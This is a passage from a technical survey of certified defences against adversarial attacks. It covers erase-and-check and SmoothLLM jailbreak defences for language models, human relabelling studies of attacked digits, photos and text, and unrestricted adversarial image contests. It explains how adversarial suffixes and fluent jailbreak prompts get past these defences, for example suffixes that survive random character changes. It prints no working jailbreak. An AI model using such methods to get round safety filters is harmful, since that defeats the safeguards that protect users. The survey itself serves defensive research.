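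The defence has to erase more combinations if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table shows the work for a 40-token prompt when the attacker may have added up to 20 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | What the defence erases | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 6.2 × 10¹¹ |

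When up to $d$ tokens are erased from a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number of checks grows as $d$ for additions at the end, $nd$ for one block, $(nd)^k$ for $k$ separate blocks, and $n^d$ for scattered tokens. With a small, fast filter, the scattered version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This caught over 90% of attacked prompts in much less time, but it gives no certificate because the sample may miss the version with exactly the added tokens removed.

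The formal guarantee is that, for any addition $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\text{filter}(P)]$$

where $P$ is a harmful prompt from some collection and each function returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The certified rate is thus the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked. Measuring it requires no attacks, and it is the same for every value of $d$.

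Llama 2, a general language model that Kumar and colleagues instructed to act as the filter, detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A smaller model, DistilBERT, trained on 400 of those prompts, detected all of the other 120. These are also the certified rates for 20 added tokens, or for any other number the operator is able to check. But 120 detections out of 120 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, and the prompts are short, direct requests from the same collection as the training examples. The theorem gives no protection for the 8% of prompts that Llama 2 missed, even when the attacker adds no tokens.

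An attacker can also reword the request. None of the shortened versions then matches the request that the filter recognised, so the guarantee depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work.

The certificate also covers only one kind of error, failing to flag a harmful prompt. A filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate on safe prompts matters too. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the defence passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. These prompts were simple questions, such as one about supply and demand. Given a harder prompt such as "Never write a blog post promoting illegal drugs", the version that erases blocks anywhere will remove "Never" and flag the rest. The guarantee requires the defence to reject some harmless texts that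 contain a harmful request, just as a certificate for one edit forced a classifier to ignore an added "not".

Accepting such false alarms lets the defence cover longer additions. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions cannot certify additions longer than half the maximum number of erased tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version, so it can certify additions up to that maximum.

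### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against automated attacks that append a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change. The defense makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge then decides whether each response is a jailbreak, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority.

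The theory assumes that the suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the defence succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If changing $k$ = 8 suffix characters is enough to defeat the attack, each copy defeats it with probability 0.78, and a vote of ten copies succeeds 99% of the time. If $k$ = 12, the same vote succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts. The result depends almost entirely on $k$, which is a property of the attack that the defender cannot determine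 from the prompt.

The SmoothLLM formula gives a weaker kind of certificate than the others. RS-Del and erase-and-check cover every text within a budget, including the one an ideal attacker would choose. The SmoothLLM formula assumes that the suffix is fragile enough, so it doesn't cover a more robust suffix, even a shorter one.

SmoothLLM nonetheless worked well against the attacks that inspired it. Suffixes from one automated attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and SmoothLLM with more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. Against an attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Changing characters also lowers performance on ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

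Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it does not hold. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell gradually and never reached zero. On Llama 2, one set of results fits the curve

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

so about 1.3% of attempts succeed however many characters change. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, $(k,\varepsilon)$-instability, under which the jailbreak may still succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero removes these surviving attacks and recovers the original guarantee.

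In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at $k$ = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters changed, they recommend ten copies. Their bound gives each copy at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote among the ten then succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

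That last figure is too optimistic, because the definition concerns a single suffix while the curve averages over many. Suppose one suffix in twenty still works after every change, and the rest fail after any change. The average success rate is 5%, as the organisation assumed, but every copy of a prompt with the durable suffix produces a jailbreak, so voting never stops it. The defence then succeeds 95% of the time, however many copies it uses. An attacker who could identify the durable suffixes would use only those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and they caution that their curves may not apply to other attacks or to models larger than the two seven-billion-parameter models they tested.

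### Certified defences since 2025

Newer defences try to replace assumptions about the attack with a budget of changed words or tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide a prompt into fixed text from the application and a user's message of $n$ tokens. The defence shows the model a random selection of $s$ tokens from the message, hides the others, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes $R$ tokens, the chance that a selection contains none of them is

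$$P_0=\binom{n-R}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

For a 20-token message with five tokens shown and two changed, $P_0$ is 0.55.

Cheng and colleagues certify a prediction against $R$ changes if the winning option leads the vote by more than $1-2P_0$. This condition is too weak. In the example, the threshold is negative, so a vote of 60% to 40% would be certified. But 45% of the selections contain a changed token, and if all of them switched sides, the winner's share would fall to 15%. A sound condition requires a lead of more than $2(1-P_0)$, which here means winning about 95% of the vote. The paper also reports that attack success fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That figure comes from running attacks, so the error in the proof does not affect it, but it is not a certified rate.

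Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace random words with synonyms and discard the copies whose meaning seems to have changed. Their certificate counts substituted words and uses the sound condition, but multiplies the required lead by a factor γ between 0 and 1, giving $2\gamma(1-P_0)$. A γ of 0.5 would halve the lead needed to certify the same number of changes. The factor represents how well the synonym step preserves meaning, so any value below 1 adds an assumption about how the system behaves on texts an attacker chooses.

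The definition of failure can limit a guarantee as much as the edit budget does. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate guarantees for any defence that averages a model's outputs over random changes to its prompt. It measures failure by the probability that the model outputs the word "sure", a common opening when a model agrees to a request, but a model can comply without using that word. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also gives a general analysis of defences that vote over altered prompts.

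*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check and SmoothLLM against attacks that do not fit their assumptions. It ran 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts, none designed to defeat these defences, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were written in fluent language, and the harmful request was part of the meaning of the whole text. Removing more tokens with erase-and-check did not change the attacks' success rate, because no shortened version exposed a plainer request. SmoothLLM's random character changes made some attacks more successful. These results do not contradict either theorem, because the prompts had no short suffix to erase or disrupt.

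## Experiments in which people relabel inputs from the certified region

Certified accuracy is calculated on the assumption that an image's original label stays correct throughout the certified ball, and people can check this by labelling images from inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) ran this check on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and found that the assumption often failed, even for a model with certificates.

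### Two kinds of error inside a ball

Tramèr and colleagues write $f(x)$ for the model's label and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the oracle label, the label human judges would give. The oracle label can also be ⊥, which means the image shows no recognisable digit. Both of their definitions start from an image $x$ that the model labels correctly and a changed image $x^*$ with $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$.

| | Sensitivity adversarial example | Invariance adversarial example |
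|---|---|---|
| Model's label | Changes: $f(x^*)\ne f(x)$ | Stays the same: $f(x^*)=f(x)$ |
| Oracle label | Stays the same, by assumption | Changes to another class: $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\bot$ |

The panda image misclassified as a "gibbon" is a sensitivity example. For an invariance example, the paper changes 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3. People read the result as a 5, while a model that is too robust still classifies it as a 3. The distance limit keeps the definition of an invariance example from being trivial. Without it, an attacker could take any ordinary digit that the model misreads as an 8 and call it an altered version of a real 8.

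The usual robust error, measured against the original label, counts a sensitivity example as an error and an invariance example as a correct answer.

A certificate rules out every sensitivity example within its radius. But if the ball around a 3 also contains an image that people read as a 5, the same certificate proves that the model misclassifies that image as a 3.

### Why no simple distance follows the label

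A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image that shares $x$'s label is closer to $x$ than every image with a different label. In symbols, whenever $\mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x_1)\ne\mathcal{O}(x_2)$,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$$

The pixel distance between two images does not determine whether a person would label them the same way. In one photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an $L_2$ change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch plainly visible. A model that labels the goldfinch correctly and keeps that label under every change of that size will mislabel the pineapple image.

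No choice of radius solves this problem, as an example from Goodfellow shows. A 4 lies at distance 2.83 from a 9 but 4.8 from a noisy, still recognisable copy of itself. A guarantee of radius 2.5 around the 4 excludes the 9 but does not cover the noisy copy, so the model may misclassify that copy. Increasing the radius to 5 covers the noisy copy but also forces the model to classify the 9 as a 4.

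A better distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with an aligned distance for digits could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. A new image of a 7 shares its label only with the stored 7, so alignment makes that example the closest, and this nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 if it does not.

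The lemma concerns a distance that is right for every pair of images, but a certificate only requires a ball small enough to exclude images with a different label. Experiments are needed to test whether the radii in use are small enough.

### Relabelling handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large changes. Their program compared a test digit with training digits of other classes, after slightly rotating, shifting and resizing them, and picked a close match. For the $L_\infty$ norm, it moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match as far as the limit allowed. For $L_0$, it was designed to copy only those groups of pixels that turned one digit into the other. The program did not use the models that the team later tested.

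It made 100 images for $L_0$ and 100 for each of two $L_\infty$ limits, 0.3 and 0.4. The 0.4 limit is generous, since an edit can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.4 and dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators gave the digit the same new label. The evaluators were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling cannot explain the results.

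| Limit on the change | New label, images made by program | New label, images made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (median of 25 pixels changed in successful images) | 55% | Not reported |
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The program's figures are lower bounds, because any search can miss label changes. At 0.4, it missed most of those that a person could find. The figure for hand-made changes is 44 of 50 images, which is compatible with a true share of about 76% to 95%.

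### A correct proof and a false conclusion

Tramèr and colleagues gave these images to a network that other researchers had trained and certified in 2019. Its certified accuracy was 87% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program made at that limit, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time, which is consistent with its certified accuracy. It agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of those images. On the hand-made images it agreed with them 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

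One could have predicted both figures from the human results alone. People gave a new label to 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a network that always kept the original label would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

The proof is still correct. It shows that, for 87% of test digits, the network predicts the test label everywhere in the ball. Those predictions are right only if the test label is also right everywhere in the ball, which is usually false at a radius of 0.4.

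The two percentages also put an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy against human labels. If the hand-edited digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a relabelled image within the limit and 87% have a certificate, so at least 75% have both. The network must be wrong somewhere in the ball around each of those digits, so its robust accuracy is at most 25%.

The team also tested models without certificates. The next table shows how often each model's label matched the one people chose, counting only images that people gave a new label.

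| Model | $L_0$ | $L_\infty$, 0.3 | $L_\infty$, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Network trained on attacked images, $L_\infty$ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Network trained on attacked images, $L_2$ limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another published defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defence agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, measured against the original labels, but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled images. Some of the other low figures don't contradict published claims, since a network trained for a limit of 0.3 isn't claimed to be robust at 0.4. The percentages are also rough, because the samples were small. Those at 0.3 are consistent with a total of 21 images, which would make the ordinary network's 33% about seven images.

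A model can ignore such large changes and still classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how clean the data are. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the collection contains nothing like the altered images. A model can therefore rely on features that predict the label within the collection but have little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 cannot raise a black pixel above 0.5 or lower a white one below it, so the attack barely changes the count.

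They make the point exactly with an artificial task. Each input has a true class $z$, either +1 or −1. Its first feature is $x_1=z/2$, and people label the input by the sign of $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, is also +1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up data it equals $z$ in, say, 99% of cases. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ has a robust accuracy of about 99% by the usual measure, because an attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can never flip that sign. But a change of just over 0.5 flips the sign of $x_1$, and with it the human label, so the attacker can make this classifier disagree with people on every input.

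### Would a smaller radius avoid the problem?

For the certificate, the problem is only that a radius of 0.4 was too large. People relabelled 88% of the hand-made images at 0.4 and 26% at 0.3, and they would relabel none at a small enough radius. The test label would then be right throughout the ball, so the certificate would guarantee correct answers there.

The reply is less successful for the model as a whole. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, with $L_\infty$ limits from 0 to 0.4, and tested them on the same relabelled digits. The networks agreed with people less often as the training limit rose. Even those trained for limits below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

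This training stops helping close to the largest change it was designed for, but its harm extends to larger changes. A network trained for changes of up to 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, and it was worse than an undefended network at noticing that a digit had become a different digit at 0.3 or 0.4.

These relabelled digits lie outside the smaller balls, so they don't refute a certificate of radius 0.1. They matter because an attacker need not stay within that radius. A model could have a valid certificate at 0.1, with the right label throughout the ball, and still be easier to fool just beyond it. However, the evidence comes only from one simple set of images and from networks trained on attacked images, without certificates.

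Tramèr and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them, which made it harder for a network to rely on accidental regularities such as the brightness count. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

### The standard limit on colour photographs

The usual $L_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that even within this limit, people no longer give some altered images their original label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger changes, of 25/255, reliably fooled human labellers on the same dataset.

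They began with a different question, whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on attacked images, using up to 100 million synthetic photographs, and fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, and $E$ remains. For synthetic images as good as real ones, $E$ came out at 0.48. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss into accuracy under attack, and at this loss it gives

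$$1.2575-0.7496\times 0.48\approx 0.90$$

So the predicted ceiling is about 90%. With the synthetic images available, $E$ is about 0.56 and the same line gives 84%. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond anything the team trained. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

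The best network they trained labelled 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack programs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published defences by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. In April 2026 this network still led its list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The runner-up, MeanSparse, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used only the AutoAttack scores and so names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

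Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and afterwards labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

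The paper's estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this experiment. The estimate is probably somewhat high for these images, because people also misread some of the originals, which are only 32 pixels square. Under the team's more careful rule, an image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, as with a horse that had come to look like a dog.

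Outdated labels made the models look more robust than they were on digits, but here they made the network look less robust than it was, because it chose the same new label as people and the benchmark counted that as an error. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

That correction could only raise the network's score, because the team looked for invalid images to remove only among the network's failures. Nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original answer. If people would now label some of these differently, those images are invariance examples, but the benchmark counts them as successes.

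Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the ceiling their formula predicts. The match is suggestive at best, since the human figure depends on three labellers from the team and on attacks against a single network. There seems to be good evidence that the standard limit allows some images that people would label differently, but the exact share is uncertain. Interval-based certified accuracy at 8/255 is still far below 90%, so other obstacles currently limit certificates more than these label changes do.

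### Checking edits to text

A text certificate likewise assumes that the permitted edits preserve the label. In the available checks of this assumption, people label text produced by attack programs, which replace words until a classifier's answer changes. If people would also change their answer, the classifier's change is not an error.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used nine attack programs to alter film and business reviews and showed the results to 378 people. Participants labeled each text positive or negative without seeing the original. They gave 28% of the altered texts the opposite label from the original. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Participants judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-written, compared with 21% of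 the unaltered ones.

The average combines programs with very different results. For two of them, people gave the original label only 55% of the time, close to chance. For four others, the rate was above 84% and could not be distinguished from the rate for unaltered reviews.

One of those four, FGA, comes from Jia and colleagues, whose synonym certificates assume that the listed substitutions preserve the label. People gave the original label to 84.2% of FGA's texts, against 88.8% of unaltered reviews, which reasonably supports that assumption. But the FGA texts in the study had at most a fifth of their words replaced, while the certificate allows an attacker to replace every word at once.

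Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a much worse result in *Adversarial GLUE*, where around 90% of automated attack texts either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. They built a benchmark from several standard language tasks and kept an altered text only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label. On sentences from film reviews, eight attack programs changed the classifiers' answers 63% of the time on average. The rate was 6% when counting only the texts that passed the whole selection process.

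The 90% figure overstates what people found. Most of the discarded texts never reached an annotator, because automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of them for failing to fool other classifiers or changing too many words. Annotators disagreed too much on 30% to 40% of the texts they saw, and gave a new label to another 20% to 30%. The relabeled share is close to the 28% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

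*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a competition for attacks on text classifiers, in which the altered text was supposed to keep its meaning, a stricter requirement than keeping its label. Manual checking found that only 11% of the altered texts did, although automatic similarity scores had been much more favourable, so such scores are a poor substitute for a human reader. The 11% figure does not conflict with the others, because a text can lose part of its meaning and keep its label, as when a bad review becomes a bad review of something else.

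Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether smaller edits were safer by comparing reviews with anything from a few percent to 40% of their words replaced. Heavier editing made the reviews less clear and more suspicious, but the number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label. Which words the program chose mattered more than how many it replaced. For digits, by contrast, reducing the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 removed most of the label changes.

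## Image contests with unlimited attacks and human judges

When an attacker modifies a labelled image, someone has to check that the label still fits. In the bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, people label each submitted image from scratch, so the attacker doesn't need a starting image and the contest doesn't need a distance limit.

Norm balls leave out almost every possible image. Brown and colleagues compared the number of possible 229 by 229 pixel images with 256 brightness levels to the number within 16 levels of any picture in an ImageNet test set. By their formula, the balls hold at most about one image in $10^{47{,}354}$. The paper prints $10^{4494}$, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The comparison overstates how much the contest adds, though, because nearly all the other images are static, which the judges would reject.

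### The rules and the reasons for them

A defender submits a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each image. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can label the images reliably and ordinary classifiers already score perfectly on random test images. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with hand-written rules, since the contest was about machine learning.

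Only confident mistakes count against a defence, so it may abstain on any attacking image, using any method. To stop a program from winning by always abstaining, the rules first require a defence to reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. The detailed rules define this as abstaining on at most a fifth of them and classifying the rest correctly. Keeping the set private makes it harder to build a program that recognises those images and abstains on everything else. Because abstaining under attack carries no penalty, a defence could still win by abstaining on every slightly unusual image. That is useful in practice only if the system can do something safe when it has no answer.

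Attackers get the program, its training code and the trained model, because Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether mistakes exist, and secrecy would make them harder to find. One confident error defeats a defence, since the goal is to have none. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a defence with a single obscure flaw from one that fails constantly.

At least three people judge each image, and one doubtful judge is enough to reject it. The bird or bicycle must be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. Toys and paintings don't count, but photorealistic computer renderings do. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) say they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so they discard ambiguous pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle. This keeps a defender from losing over a matter of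 opinion. The rules also exclude a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, which any driver would recognise and might need to avoid.

Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers "staked" it by offering a small reward for breaking it. Attackers would compete for the other half. The organisers planned to publish attacks every week, and a new defence would have to withstand all the earlier ones. Each team could upload only ten images a day because people had to judge them. Defenders could appeal against a judgment, and a review board would re-examine every image the judges had rejected before paying the main prize. The proposal did not set the size of the prize.

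### A warm-up but no contest on record

Brown and colleagues began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks and no human judges. It included 1,000 images from an $L_\infty$ attack, 1,000 rotated or shifted images and 100 images from an $L_2$ attack. The scoreboard in their repository lists each model's accuracy when it answers on 80% of the images and abstains on the rest.

| Model | Clean images | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_2$ attack |
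|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had already shown that a trivial program could completely stop both norm-ball attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the class boundary that one attack tried to follow, and the rounding hid the small confidence changes that the other needed, so both attacks failed even though misclassified images still existed. Nothing indicates that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, who submitted the perfect entry, used a trick like this, but the score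 alone doesn't rule it out.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes training a model on the bird-or-bicycle images with a version of TRADES. It calls the threat model unrestricted but lists specific changes, such as rotation, resizing and at least 17 common corruptions. In its examples, the model still correctly labelled attacked pictures of bicycles "bicycle", but the attacks had added obvious bird features. Judges in the open contest might have rejected such pictures as ambiguous.

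After the perfect entry, the organisers announced in the repository that they were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository lists no staked defence, open-phase result or prize. The code that Brown and colleagues published was last changed in September 2020. There appears to be no public record that the open phase began or that anyone won a prize, so the full rules remain untested.

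### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A later competition did take place, with about 100 teams and 3,007 submissions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules. Teams competed only as attackers, altering photographs that the organisers' models classified correctly to try to make those models misclassify them.

In the first two stages, a program multiplied three scores: the share of images that fooled the model, how closely the altered images as a group resembled real photographs, and how similar each image looked to its original. Chen and colleagues included the similarity score to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online. An unrelated photograph of a bird would be a valid attack in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

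For the final, the organisers ran the best teams' programs on 5,000 private images, and people scored the results that fooled the model. Five people compared each altered image with its original. The final score was

$$\sum_{x'\ \text{fools the model}} S_s(x')\,\frac{S_q(x')}{5}$$

where $S_s$ is 1 if a majority thought the image still had the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is its average quality rating out of 5. The maximum was 5,000.

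| Team | Images that fooled the model, stage two | Machine score, stage two | Final score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv ranked fourth of these five by machine score but second after people judged the images. The winning score is 44% of the maximum, which doesn't mean that 44% of the attacks succeeded. AdvRandom reported an average quality of 2.85, which implies that about 78% of its final images fooled the model. The score doesn't show how many of those images kept their meaning, because one image that lost its meaning can lower the score as much as several images of mediocre quality.

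The quality rating also favored attacks that made small changes. AdvRandom, the winning entry, searched inside $L_\infty$ balls even though the competition was unrestricted. It limited the change to any pixel value to between 4 and 64 brightness steps out of 255, choosing for each photograph the smallest limit that seemed likely to work. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, by contrast, an obviously edited photograph is as good as a subtly edited one if the judges all agree that it shows a real bird.

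### What people noticed in published attacks

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turned the idea of an unrestricted example into a formal definition. It starts with an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the model $f$ gets right. The attacker applies some transformation that no $L_p$ limit defines, and the result $x'$ must meet three conditions:

1. People's most common label for $x'$ is the same as for $x$.
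2. The model's label $f(x')$ differs from that label.
3. $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]|\le\Delta$, where $R_H$ is a person's rating of whether the image looks modified and $\Delta$ is a chosen tolerance.

The condition on appearance compares averages, so it describes an attack's output as a whole better than it describes any single picture. Fazlija and colleagues present the definition as a precise version of earlier descriptions, including the one by Brown and colleagues, but it fits the ImageNet competition better than it fits Brown and colleagues' contest. An attacker could win that contest with a photograph of an odd-looking bicycle, but the photograph has no original to compare it with, so it falls outside this definition.

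They then tested six published attacks with 346 participants. Three attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models. All six targeted an ImageNet classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The language model GPT-4o also rated the images, and the last column shows how often it gave an altered image a negative rating.

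| Attack | People | Attempts that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF (colour) | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
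| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 rating points. The gaps ranged from 1.1 for AdvPP to 2.7 for NCF, so none of the attacks came close to passing as unaltered. GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating but missed most of AdvPP's alterations.

The human results are mean ratings, so they don't give the share of altered images that people detected. Participants also knew they were looking for edits, and someone glancing at a picture would probably notice fewer. More importantly for robustness, nobody asked them what the pictures showed, so the study tests whether people notice the alteration but not whether they would keep the original label. People might well choose a different label for ACA's images, which often only vaguely resembled the originals.

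NCF produced the most conspicuous images of the six attacks, but they fooled the classifier twice as often as those of any other attack. If people can still name the objects in them, NCF is the most dangerous of the six when the attacker doesn't need the changes to go unnoticed.

NCF's scores on automatic measures of image quality were badly misleading. It had the best score on a measure closely related to the one the ImageNet competition used to score resemblance to real photographs. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to leave the final ranking to people.

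In a seventh study, 50 people rated real images and images altered by an unrestricted variant of that competition's winning method. Average ratings were −0.52 for the altered images and 0.49 for the real ones, similar to AdvPP's. But the variant fooled this classifier on only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%). The variant and the target both differ from those in the competition, so the drop from about 78% can't be attributed to either change alone. The result still shows that an attack's success rate against one model can be a poor guide to its success against another.

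### Reading ninety unbroken days

If the bird-or-bicycle contest had opened, attackers with the model on their own computers could have tried millions of images privately and uploaded only those it got wrong. A defence would then have survived either because they found no such image or because the judges rejected every one they found. Rejected pictures that were almost clear enough would be a bad sign for the defence, because a slightly better picture might have won. The review board's final check would therefore matter a good deal.

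Attackers would pick their images after seeing the model's answers, so the number of failed uploads would not limit the failure rate. Twenty teams using their full allowance would upload 18,000 images in 90 days. If those images were instead drawn at random from the ones a system meets in use, zero successes would put the failure rate below about 1 in 6,000, with 95% confidence.

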